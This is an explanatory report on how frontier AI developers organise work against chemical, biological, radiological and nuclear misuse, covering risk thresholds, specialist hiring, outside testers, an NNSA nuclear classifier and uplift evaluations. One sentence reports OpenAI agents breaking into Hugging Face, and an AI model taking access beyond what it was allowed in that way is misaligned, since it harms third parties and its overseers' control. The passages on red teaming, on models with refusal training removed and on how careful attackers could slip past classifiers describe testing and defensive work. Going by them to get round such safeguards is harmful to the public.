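# How frontier AI developers organise their work against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse: specialist staff, published risk reports and grants to outside groups

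## What CBRN safety work at an AI developer is for

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, the four classes of weapon that can cause mass casualties. CBRN safety work at an AI developer aims to keep the company's models from helping anyone build or use such a weapon. Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind all do this work under published policies that they revise from time to time.

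AI developers need weapons and biosecurity specialists because a large language model that has learned from the scientific literature will answer questions on virology or toxicology as readily as any others, and somebody has to decide which answers would be dangerous. Engineers without a background in the subject would struggle to decide this, since harmless and harmful biology often look alike. In a post on the biology safeguards of its Fable 5 model, Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Blocking every question about toxins would stop work of that kind, but the company adds that sophisticated actors know how to exploit the ambiguity and make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

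There is also some evidence that people attempt biological misuse of AI models. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) listed such misuse among seven kinds of abuse that it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company selected its most notable cases rather than typical ones, so they are evidence that attempts happen but provide little information about how often.

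Specialists describe how an attacker might use a model, then use that description to write rules for what the model may answer and tests of what it can do. The company uses the test results to decide which safeguards to put around the model. It publishes an account of the results and safeguards, which lets outsiders check the reasoning up to a point, as companies withhold some details. Since a developer controls only its own models, some also give money or model access to outside groups that work on the same threats. Early errors affect the later steps. If the specialists picture the wrong attacker, for example, the tests will measure the wrong skill and the published account will reassure people about the wrong thing.

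### The four classes and what limits an attacker

Chemical weapons injure or kill with toxic substances. Biological weapons use microorganisms, some of which spread from person to person, or toxins that living things produce. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, while a nuclear weapon gets its explosive energy from splitting or fusing atoms.

Someone who wants one of these weapons may lack the knowledge, the materials or the practical skill. A text model can supply knowledge directly and can perhaps coach a person in the practical skills, but it cannot supply materials. Materials are the main obstacle to making nuclear and radiological weapons. They also matter for chemical and biological weapons, but a lack of knowledge and skill is a bigger part of what keeps people from making them.

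Anthropic used this reasoning to narrow its own analysis. In a footnote to the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), the company says it used to assess all four CBRN categories but now covers only chemical and biological weapons "for the time being". It argues that knowledge can accelerate the development of these two much more, whereas access to materials holds back radiological and nuclear threats. Its usage policy still prohibits all four. The company says it is working closely with the US Department of Energy to check that it models the risk from nuclear weapons adequately.

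OpenAI had already made the same change. Its first policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, tracked all four classes. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks biological and chemical capabilities and places nuclear and radiological ones among its "Research Categories", areas where OpenAI is still developing its understanding of the threat and its tests. In those areas, OpenAI plans to heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government, allowing for the handling of classified information. This suggests a second obstacle, which Anthropic's footnote does not mention: a private company can hardly write and mark a test on nuclear weapon design if the right answers are secret.

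The materials argument seems strong when the threat is a lone attacker. It is weaker when the threat is a state that already has the materials but is short of expertise, and in that case the arrangement with the Department of Energy matters more than anything in the published analysis.

Among chemical and biological threats, Anthropic gives priority to biological ones with pandemic potential. It believes an attacker with chemical weapons would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks to cause catastrophic harm, which would give the authorities chances to detect the campaign before then. They would have no such warning of a pandemic, and its consequences are so large that the expected harm is substantial even if very few people ever try to cause one. The company also thinks AI could lower the barriers of knowledge and skill more for biological threats than for chemical ones. It continues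 to examine chemical threats, at lower priority.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI ranks biological threats above chemical ones, because it considers them potentially more severe. It therefore prioritises biological tests and uses their results as the indicator for the whole category, including chemistry, a step Anthropic does not spell out. This saves effort, but a model that is more capable in chemistry than in biology could receive too low a rating.

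Practical skill is the barrier that specialists argue about most. Much laboratory competence is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. If this knowledge is essential, a beginner may be unable to carry out the work even when a model explains everything perfectly. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by RAND, a US research institute, argues that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier are flawed and may create a false sense of security. Its evidence includes the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case shows that a determined person can get further than experts might assume, but it involves chemistry and applies only in part to work with living organisms. Anthropic takes no side and lists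 the disagreement among its reasons for being unsure how much its models would help a real attacker.

### Two kinds of attacker

The developers' policies focus on two kinds of attacker. One is an individual, or a member of a small group, with modest resources and a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wants a chemical or biological weapon of a kind that already exists. Anthropic notes that terrorists have used such weapons before, though rarely and with limited casualties. The concern is that a model could give a novice the abilities of an expert. This attacker would use the model as a tutor, and Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need to consult it repeatedly because the work would take months.

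The other kind of attacker already has scientific training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective 8 July 2026) gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhD graduates from leading universities. Such a team would try to make a novel weapon, possibly worse than any in the historical record, and would use the model in place of a colleague it cannot recruit. Harm would require several individually unlikely events, including a well-funded effort that breaches international agreements. But Anthropic cites the US Intelligence Community's 2026 threat assessment, according to which several states probably maintain active offensive programmes.

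Developers need separate tests for how much a model could help novice and expert attackers. A beginner may benefit a great deal from an explanation that a trained virologist would find elementary, so a model can be dangerous in a novice's hands well before it is of any use to an expert.

### Uplift and the capability thresholds

Developers measure how much a model could help an attacker by its uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources such as the internet. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance by the developer, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for this field. CB-1 covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use known weapons. CB-2, which Anthropic reworded in May 2026, covers novel weapons. A model reaches it when it can "functionally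 substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier, so that a well-resourced team no longer needs one of the few hundred or so leading specialists. OpenAI's nearest equivalents are its High and Critical levels.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What they could make | What the developer plans to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Known chemical or biological weapons with potential for catastrophic damage | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections |
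| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant background | Known biological or chemical threats | Require strong safeguards before release, and security controls during development |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | Novel weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers |
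| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody at all if the model can run the whole process through connected equipment | A highly dangerous novel threat, or, where the model works alone, a regulated or novel biological one | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

ASL-3 protections are Anthropic's stronger set of safeguards. They include classifiers (separate models that read prompts and answers and block the dangerous ones), checks on users the company exempts from the classifiers, and measures against theft of the model. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. At these levels, a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes measures to reduce that risk.

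The two pairs in the table match closely but not exactly. OpenAI's Critical level also covers a model that needs no human at all, and CB-2 has no equivalent. The baselines differ too. OpenAI compares the help a novice gets with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic, for CB-2, imagines a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the date is sensible because a baseline of whatever is currently on the market would rise with each release. The industry could then pass the danger point in a series of small steps, without any single model appearing to add much.

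The larger difference is in what happens once a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's text calls for a halt at Critical. In its policy, Anthropic promises to delay development in certain competitive situations, but only for models it terms "highly capable", which it defines by their ability to automate AI research. A model that crossed only CB-2 would not trigger those promises. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but this is a statement of intent that leaves the decision with its management.

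In practice, both companies have taken precautions without waiting for proof that a model has crossed the lower threshold. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, as High in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models under ASL-3 protections "potentially do meet" the CB-1 description and that its uncertainty was high. A "High" or "ASL-3" label therefore does not mean that anyone has demonstrated the danger.

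Anthropic and OpenAI have each judged a model to be below their upper thresholds. MCNAIR, a group of outside reviewers who examined the evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, reports that Anthropic concluded the model could not replace the specialised expertise that CB-2 describes. OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development released on 30 October 2026, as High and not Critical, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026).

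### From 2023 to the present

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI dates its first framework to December of that year and says it wrote the document well before models approached their present abilities, to guide what the company would do when they did. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic committed in the original RSP to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with that promise in May 2025.

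In between, the company had loosened the system. From October 2024, "ASL" referred only to groups of safeguards, not to models as well, and separate capability thresholds showed when a model needed them. In March 2025, the company added a threshold for substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states (Anthropic, 2026), a forerunner of CB-2. It first put the system to real use two months later with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with them.

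Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry and "cannot commit to following" alone. The company argues that the danger depends on all developers together, and that if a careful company stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument, but any competitor could use it to excuse itself. It also makes the policy depend more heavily on outsiders being able to see what the company is doing.

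The same rewrite introduced risk reports, which are meant to provide that view. Developers were already publishing a system card with each new model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. A risk report comes out every three to six months and covers the whole company, including, under certain conditions, models that only its own staff use. In it, Anthropic must assess whether its safeguards are working, how much risk remains from its own models, and how much would remain across the industry if every developer behaved as it does. It must then explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. A reader can learn from a system card that a model is good at virology, and should be able to learn from the risk report what would keep an attacker from using that ability. Anthropic may redact the public version, but since July 2026 its policy has required it to disclose that it has done so.

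Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026 and its second on 14 August. The headline of The Next Web's article, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, refers to a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in the second report. By then such documents were no longer purely voluntary. According to GovAI, the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

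OpenAI's policy is now the less settled of the two. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and its Astra model had neared the critical threshold for cyberattacks. Biological risk did not prompt the revision, and OpenAI was still using the High and Critical levels for GPT-Rosalind-6 in October. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), posted on 18 November, describes a safety review that a model must pass at each stage, from training through use by employees to public release. The post is mainly about keeping models contained and under control, rather than stopping users who want a weapon, but the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders, advises on both.

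## The specialists developers hire and the outside experts they pay

Anthropic and OpenAI publish little about the staff who turn these policies into refusals, tests and decisions about individual users, but they describe the work in some detail in job advertisements.

Public interest in the advertisements began in January 2026, when a reader sent the journalist Alex Konrad an Anthropic listing for a manager of policy on chemical weapons and explosives. Konrad's *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?* (2026) covered it alongside a similar listing from OpenAI. The BBC covered the story in March, and other outlets followed, including Semafor with *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026). By July, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026), Anthropic had 32 openings for people to prevent dangerous uses of its models. That total seems to include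 analysts of financial scams and cybercrime, so the number of weapons jobs was probably smaller.

### What each job produces

Policy managers write the rules on what help a model may give and what it must refuse. Anthropic's job advert, *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives*, describes a good candidate as having a doctorate in chemistry or a related field, at least five years' experience of defence against chemical weapons or explosives, and knowledge of dirty bombs, which scatter radioactive material with ordinary explosives. The job formally requires only a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. The new manager would also design tests, work out how an attacker might proceed, read users' conversations for violations and respond to urgent cases. Giving one person so many duties may mean that Anthropic had few people to share the chemical work at the time.

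The nearest equivalent is OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager*, a senior post for someone with a strong background in chemistry, biology or biosecurity. This person sorts chemical and biological risks into a taxonomy that OpenAI uses in its training data, tests and monitoring. If the taxonomy omits a risk, OpenAI might fail to train the model to refuse related requests, to test whether it refuses them, and to notice when users make them.

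Researchers build the tests, which is the main work in the OpenAI job that the press compared with Anthropic's. OpenAI wants its *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks* to design tests around realistic threats, keep older tests up to date, and write up the results for system cards and for the leaders who decide on launches. The headlines about weapons experts fit this job poorly. Despite the title, OpenAI does not ask for any training in biology or chemistry. It asks for experience in fields such as machine-learning engineering, and the work extends to cyberattacks and other severe risks.

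In January, Konrad had found a more senior OpenAI job called *Research Lead, Chemical & Biological Risk*. The person in this role designs and runs all of the company's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. This job also requires experience in machine learning, and OpenAI lists a background in biosecurity as "nice to have".

In 2025, Anthropic advertised for a *Research Engineer/Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke)*, a role that combines deep expertise in nuclear physics, engineering or security with the ability to build classifiers and tests. The company acknowledges that this combination is rare. Some of the duties extend beyond preventing misuse of Claude, such as training models to detect nuclear material from sensor data as part of the wider effort against nuclear proliferation.

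Enforcement analysts judge what real users are doing. On 12 July 2026, Anthropic advertised for one analyst to cover nuclear and radiological misuse and another to cover chemicals and explosives. According to *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026), the analyst reads conversations and quickly decides whether a user is doing harmless research or making a credible attempt at harm. Analysts share on-call duty with the policy staff and may have to read disturbing material. The nuclear analyst needs a degree or professional experience in a nuclear-related field, and experience enforcing rules on a large online platform. Expertise in nuclear security or non-proliferation is an advantage but not required. An analyst who meets these requirements may know enough to recognise a conversation that a more senior colleague should see, but one with a general physics degree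 could miss a request that only a weapons specialist would recognise as important.

When Anthropic was hiring for the nuclear post, it had already dropped nuclear and radiological threats from the analysis in its risk reports, but it still wanted staff to look for them among its users.

Threat investigators look for organised misuse. Enforcement analysts usually begin with a suspicious conversation, whereas Anthropic's *Technical CBRN-E Threat Investigator* (the E stands for explosives) searches large datasets for patterns of behaviour and tries to identify the people behind them. The investigator also writes intelligence reports and deals with government agencies. Anthropic is particularly interested in specialists in chemical defence or biodefence who can also write database queries and code, and it counts an active Top Secret clearance as an advantage.

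OpenAI has a separate post for red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful help from a model so that the company can fix the weaknesses they find. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* calls for at least eight years of technical CBRN experience. The specialist would plan these tests and manage OpenAI's "bio bounty" programmes, in which outside researchers attempt set challenges and can win awards for what they find.

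The two companies organise these staff differently. Anthropic groups much of the work in its Safeguards organisation, which builds its policies, tests and enforcement systems. The enforcement analysts work there, as does the nuclear researcher, who is in a team for "Dangerous Asymmetric Harms". Anthropic does not name a team for the chemical weapons manager, but its *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026) places a closely comparable role in Safeguards. The threat investigators belong to a Threat Intelligence team. At OpenAI, the policy manager, the researcher and the research lead belong to Safety Systems, with the researcher in its Preparedness team. The red teaming specialist belongs to Intelligence and Investigations, which looks for abuse of the company's products. OpenAI's arrangement puts some distance between the people who build the safeguards and the person who tries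 to break them. Anthropic's should make it easier for an analyst who spots a new kind of misuse to get the rules changed.

### Pay

| Post | Background the company asks for | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy manager, chemical weapons and explosives | Doctorate in a relevant field, five or more years in weapons defence | $245,000–285,000 |
| Anthropic, enforcement analyst, radiological and nuclear | Nuclear-related degree or experience, platform enforcement | $245,000–285,000 |
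| Anthropic, nuclear and radiological researcher | Nuclear expertise and machine learning | $315,000–340,000 |
| OpenAI, biosafety red teaming specialist | At least eight years of technical CBRN work | $158,400–320,000 |
| OpenAI, model policy manager | Chemistry, biology or biosecurity, and policies for AI models | $207,000–295,000 |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical risk researcher (June 2026) | Machine-learning engineering | $295,000–445,000 |
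| OpenAI, chemical and biological research lead | Machine learning and building safeguards at scale | $460,000 |

OpenAI offers equity on top of these salaries, so the totals are higher.

Press reports disagree about the top salary for OpenAI's researcher. The Jerusalem Post, drawing on the BBC, gave $455,000 in the spring, while Axios gave $445,000 in July. Most of the difference is explained by a change in the listed salary range. On 21 January 2026 the job appeared as OpenAI's *Researcher, Preparedness* (2026), at $310,000 to $460,000. OpenAI later gave the same listing its biological and chemical title, and by June it had lowered the range to $295,000 to $445,000, as Axios reported. None of the listings has a maximum of $455,000, a figure that may come from rounding or from converting the salary between dollars and pounds.

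Both companies pay more for machine learning than for knowledge of weapons. Anthropic's minimum pay for its nuclear researcher, who must be able to build AI systems, is $30,000 above the maximum for its chemical weapons manager. At OpenAI, a research lead with no background in biology could earn $140,000 more than the best-paid red teaming specialist. The likely reason is that many AI companies compete for the same engineers, while far fewer employers compete for experts in nerve agents. But pay also gives some indication of rank. OpenAI expects its research lead to make "decisive calls on technical trade-offs" in biological risk, so the person with the most say over the safeguards may have to rely on colleagues for the biology.

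### Outside testers and their clients

Developers also pay outside organisations to design tests or grade the results. Anthropic has used the consultancy Deloitte, the non-profit biosecurity group SecureBio, the American scientific contractor Signature Science and the British AI company Faculty. Buying this help makes sense when a developer needs a virologist for only a few weeks a year, to write very difficult laboratory questions. An outside grader can also mark answers without knowing which came from people who used the model, which is harder to arrange among colleagues.

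Outside testers have a conflict of interest because the developer is their client. It chooses the tester, pays for the work, decides how much time and access the tester gets, and normally controls what it publishes about the results in its own system card. A firm that wants another contract has a reason not to embarrass the developer, and a group that also receives grants from the developer has more to lose. Testers could also be biased towards finding danger. An organisation that sells biosecurity testing will get more work if AI looks dangerous, and its reputation with governments would suffer if it passed a model that later helped an attacker. Financial auditors face a similar conflict, but they work to standards that their clients did not write.

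A bounty programme gives outside researchers a better incentive, because they win awards for exposing a weakness and have little to gain by calling a model safe. OpenAI still keeps a good deal of control, since its red teaming specialist reviews applications, revises the challenge questions and leads the final review of biological risk before the company makes an award.

Anthropic has gone further by agreeing to have evaluators work inside the company. In September 2026 it announced on its *Partnerships* page that Accenture, another consultancy, would help provide independent evaluation, and that both firms expected to invest at least $1 billion in this capacity over five years. Evaluators on the premises can see more than a contractor who receives a finished model. But the arrangement covers frontier AI in general, so it may or may not bring in more people who understand weapons. Accenture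 also has a large investment that depends on good relations with Anthropic.

### Nuclear work with the US Department of Energy

Private testers are of limited use on nuclear weapons because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude in a secure environment. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that let the company's staff use it.

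Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, which it announced in August 2025. The NNSA could not reveal certain secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic generated hundreds of these from examples the NNSA provided and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA confirmed that the scores matched the correct labels and suggested improvements, and the two sides repeated the process.

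In this preliminary test the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), from a trade publication on the nuclear industry, repeated the overall figure of 96%. That figure is a limited guide to how the classifier would perform in real use, where almost all conversations about nuclear subjects are innocent. Since every error was a missed weapons query, the percentages imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, which left few harmless prompts that the classifier could wrongly flag. If there were 300 prompts, for example, about 80 would have been harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless conversations would still have had a one-in-five chance of raising no false alarms. Among real users, the same 2% error rate could easily produce more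 false alarms than there are genuine threats.

The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic tried it on a portion of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about current affairs, and a second system that reviews flagged conversations together had to correct the mistake. The classifier also caught harmful prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but their prompts were deliberately concerning, and a careful attacker would try to sound innocent. The classifier also relies on indicators the NNSA was free to share, so any warning signs too secret to share are presumably missing, and more testing would not fix that.

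Anthropic presents the project as a model for other companies and said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for developers of the most capable models. The partnership is the best answer to the worry that companies are assessing their own work, because the NNSA knows far more about nuclear weapons than Anthropic does and does not need its fees. But the two also had a commercial link through the Department of Energy, which was an Anthropic customer. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported in February that Claude was available across the department's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 people.

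That month, President Trump ordered federal agencies to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology after a dispute between the company and the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. Salem reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company. Relations had improved by October, when Anthropic promised $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for scientific discovery with AI. It is unclear whether the NNSA kept testing Claude in the meantime. The episode shows that a dispute about something else could easily cut a developer off from the only people qualified to check its nuclear safeguards.

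OpenAI works with the same laboratories, but mostly as a supplier. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* describes an agreement to give about 15,000 scientists access to its models, for purposes that include securing nuclear materials and reducing the risk of nuclear war. OpenAI researchers with security clearance would review some of the government's uses and advise on safety, whereas the NNSA's staff were checking what Claude might reveal.

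Former officials also advise Anthropic through a council on national security and the public sector. Its eleven original members included former leaders from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy (Anthropic, 2025). The council's main task is to find valuable government uses for AI and deepen partnerships, so it adds little to the company's defences against misuse.

### What the companies do not disclose

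A job advertisement shows that a company wants to hire someone, but not that anyone took the job or that the team is large enough for its task. Anthropic first posted the chemical weapons job on 13 January 2026 and advertised it again on 28 April. It may not have filled the post by then, or it may have wanted a second manager.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes how many CBRN specialists it employs, what it spends on them, or how many of these vacancies it has filled. Anthropic told Axios that it employs hundreds of people dedicated to safety, but that number includes staff working on every kind of harm, not only CBRN misuse.

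It is also unclear whether a specialist can stop a release. Anthropic told applicants for the nuclear research job that their assessments would "directly inform AI model release decisions", and OpenAI wants its researcher to produce reports that its leaders can trust during important launches. Neither company offers a veto in these advertisements. Without one, a specialist who thought a model too dangerous to release would have to persuade someone more senior.

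Even less is known about other developers. Google DeepMind advertised for a research scientist in biosecurity more than a year before Konrad wrote his article. He searched LinkedIn for chemical weapons and explosives jobs at other AI start-ups and found none, but companies may have already filled such posts, given them vaguer titles or hired contractors. Reporters have concentrated on Anthropic and OpenAI, so their coverage doesn't show whether Meta, Microsoft or xAI have comparable staff.

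### Private weapons expertise and public oversight

Critics object mainly to the lack of outside oversight of these specialists. Sofi (2026) argues in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering to Them* that AI companies are building a private system of arms control. He compares the new staff to the verification officers of international bodies, who work under treaties and answer to governments. But the companies' specialists answer to a chief executive and a board in a competitive market and, he writes, "can be overruled by commercial considerations" or dismissed.

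Sofi's main example is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states and a system of verification under international law. The OPCW wants to work with AI companies, but it cannot require them to submit their tests for review or consult the OPCW before releasing a model. Sofi would require developers to give their CBRN test results to an outside body with the expertise to assess them. He also thinks companies have concentrated on pandemics and neglected chemical, explosive and radiological attacks, which may kill fewer people but are easier to carry out.

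A policy manager at Anthropic, who decides what the company's own product may say, is more like a safety engineer at a chemical plant than an OPCW inspector, who checks whether a state is keeping its promises. Nobody expects the engineer to be independent of the plant's owner, but a public inspector can visit and check the engineer's work. AI developers mostly lack such an inspector. Sofi's proposal would add one and let the companies keep their specialists, so the flaw in the comparison with verification officers doesn't undermine it. However, he overstates the case when he writes that these specialists have no counterparts of comparable technical depth in government. The NNSA is clearly such a counterpart for nuclear weapons, though its work with Anthropic is voluntary and covers only one of the four classes.

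Anthropic has replied publicly that it regularly hires experts in sensitive fields to test its systems and strengthen its defences before it releases a model, and that it names the exact harm in a job title to attract the right people. OpenAI says that its policy manager will consult outside specialists in biosecurity, biodefence and chemical safety. The companies' statements reasonably explain why they need the staff, but not who should check the staff's conclusions. Anthropic is closer to its critics on that question than one might expect, because it argues that the danger depends on all developers together. Sofi agrees with GovAI, though, that the company has done less to bring about industry-wide rules than that argument requires.

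A related complaint is that the companies are drawing expertise away from the state. Axios concluded that talent is "flocking to the private sector instead of government", and The Next Web's *Anthropic's job ads read like a threat assessment* added that fewer than one in a hundred people with doctorates in AI go into government. That statistic doesn't cover weapons specialists. The job advertisements are better evidence. Anthropic says that strong candidates for its chemical weapons job may have worked for the OPCW, the International Atomic Energy Agency or a national laboratory, and in June 2026 its advertisement for a *Technical CBRN-E Threat Investigator* appeared on a job board for careers in government.

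The companies do recruit from public bodies, but the effect depends on how many people leave. A few dozen departures would hardly affect public laboratories with thousands of staff. They could matter more in a small field, and Anthropic assumes in its CB-2 threshold that only a few hundred or so people have the rarest skills. It is impossible to say whether public bodies have lost much without knowing how many specialists the companies have hired, and from where. The companies might also argue that an expert prevents more harm by setting the rules for a widely used model than by working in a government office, which is plausible as long as the company listens to the expert.

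### The risk of handling weapons knowledge

Some critics worry about bringing weapons knowledge into an AI company at all. The Jerusalem Post reports warnings that efforts to stop models from giving out dangerous information may expose the models to more of it during training and testing, even if developers instruct them not to use it. No international treaty covers the use of AI in connection with such weapons, so the companies set their own rules for this material.

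The concern has some basis. Anthropic's nuclear researcher would maintain "nuclear threat datasets", and OpenAI's taxonomy of chemical and biological risks feeds into training. But the danger depends on what the company does with the material. A model learns nothing from a question that developers use only to test it once it is finished, provided they keep the question and its answer out of later training data. Teaching a model to refuse requires examples of dangerous requests, but not necessarily correct answers to them. The greater risk may be theft or carelessness, because a well-organised collection of test questions, model answers and plausible plans of attack would help an attacker even without the model.

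Anthropic's response, according to The Jerusalem Post, is that the chemical weapons job is in line with others it has created in sensitive fields. This shows only that the company has handled such material before. Its work with the NNSA is a better answer, because the agency decided what it could safely share and both sides tested the classifier on artificial conversations. OpenAI limits its researcher's job to US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum because the work may involve export-controlled technical data. This reduces the legal risk of passing secrets to foreign nationals, but it would not stop an intruder or a careless employee.

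Refusing to handle the knowledge would also have drawbacks, because a company with nobody able to recognise dangerous answers could neither test for them nor block them. There is therefore a strong case for employing specialists, but it supports limiting the most sensitive material to as few people as possible and leaving some of it with the government.

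## How tests decide whether a model could help make weapons

Once specialists have described an attacker, the company must find out how much a model would help that person. The cheapest test is a written quiz, which software can mark in minutes. Developers also set the model long tasks on a computer and ask weapons experts to question it for days. In the most expensive tests, people try to do part of an attacker's work, on paper or in a laboratory, some with the model and some without it.

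Anthropic used most of these methods on Claude Opus 4 and described them in the model's system card in May 2025. The company separates tests that can rule a danger out from tests that can rule it in. A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the dangerous ability. A high score is much weaker evidence that the model is dangerous, because a real attack involves much that the test leaves out. To establish danger, a developer needs harder tests, usually with human participants. Most of Anthropic's tests could only rule danger out, so they stop being useful once models do well on them.

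### Knowledge questions and computer tasks

One of the most common quizzes is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio wrote to measure how well a model can solve practical problems in a virology laboratory. Each question lists several statements, and the model scores only if it picks every true one and no false ones. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Anthropic used that figure as its threshold, which an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already passed. The company therefore considers the test saturated, meaning models now score too high for the result to rule out that they could help make weapons.

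The same has happened to most public biology tests, according to Ho and Berg's 2025 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. This affected some companies more than others, since such quizzes made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg consider the virology test more informative than the alternatives because it targets know-how that is hard to find in writing. In one of the weaker tests, the model must find errors that the testers have inserted into a published laboratory protocol, but a real attacker could look up the correct version.

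A model is less likely to have seen secret questions in training, but its scores on them can still be unreliable. Deloitte wrote 33 questions on biological weapons for Anthropic, which set its threshold at matching or beating human experts on more than 80% of them. Claude Opus 4 beat the experts on 17, one fewer than each of two older, generally weaker models. Anthropic considered the scores unreliable because people had marked the answers by hand.

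In a multi-step computer task, the model must complete a long piece of work using search tools and biology software. Anthropic used two such tasks, developed with outside firms, and expected a model to get every part right. It treated a score below 50% as reassuring and one above 80% as a sign that the model had reached the threshold for known weapons. Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Both figures are generous, because the first is the best result from five attempts and the second requires only one success in five. A novice who could not tell a good attempt from a bad one would get less out of the model, but generous scoring makes sense for a test meant to rule out danger.

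Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model that Anthropic released on the same day, scored 55% and 63.5%. Both scores fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rule was to look at other evidence. Anthropic did so, relying largely on tests that involved people, and released Sonnet 4 without ASL-3 protections. Computer tasks alone cannot show whether a model could help make weapons, because nobody tries out the model's instructions to see whether they work.

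### Expert red teaming

Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days questioning the Claude 4 models about difficult steps in weapons development. They used the ordinary versions as well as "helpful-only" ones, from which Anthropic had removed the training that makes a model refuse. They wrote a report, rather than giving a score, on whether it would be riskier to release each model without ASL-3 protections.

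The experts thought Claude Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process. They also found that it made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Unlike a fixed quiz, an expert can press for details when an answer is vague and find the step where the model stops being useful. But an expert also knows what to ask and recognises wrong answers, while a beginner may not, so these conversations can overstate how much a beginner would get from the model. Another panel might also have reached a different conclusion, and outsiders have no score to check.

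### Anthropic's planning trial

In a planning trial, people without weapons expertise write a plan for acquiring a weapon, and graders compare plans written with and without access to a model. Anthropic recruited groups of eight to ten people through two contractors and gave them up to two days. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric, which Anthropic keeps secret.

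Anthropic reported average scores of 25% for the control group, 42% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% for the group with Claude Opus 4. It calculated uplift by dividing each group's score by the control group's, which gave 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. (The rounded scores give slightly lower figures.) Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable. With a control score of 25%, the Opus 4 group would have had to average 70%, 7 points more than it did, to reach that limit.

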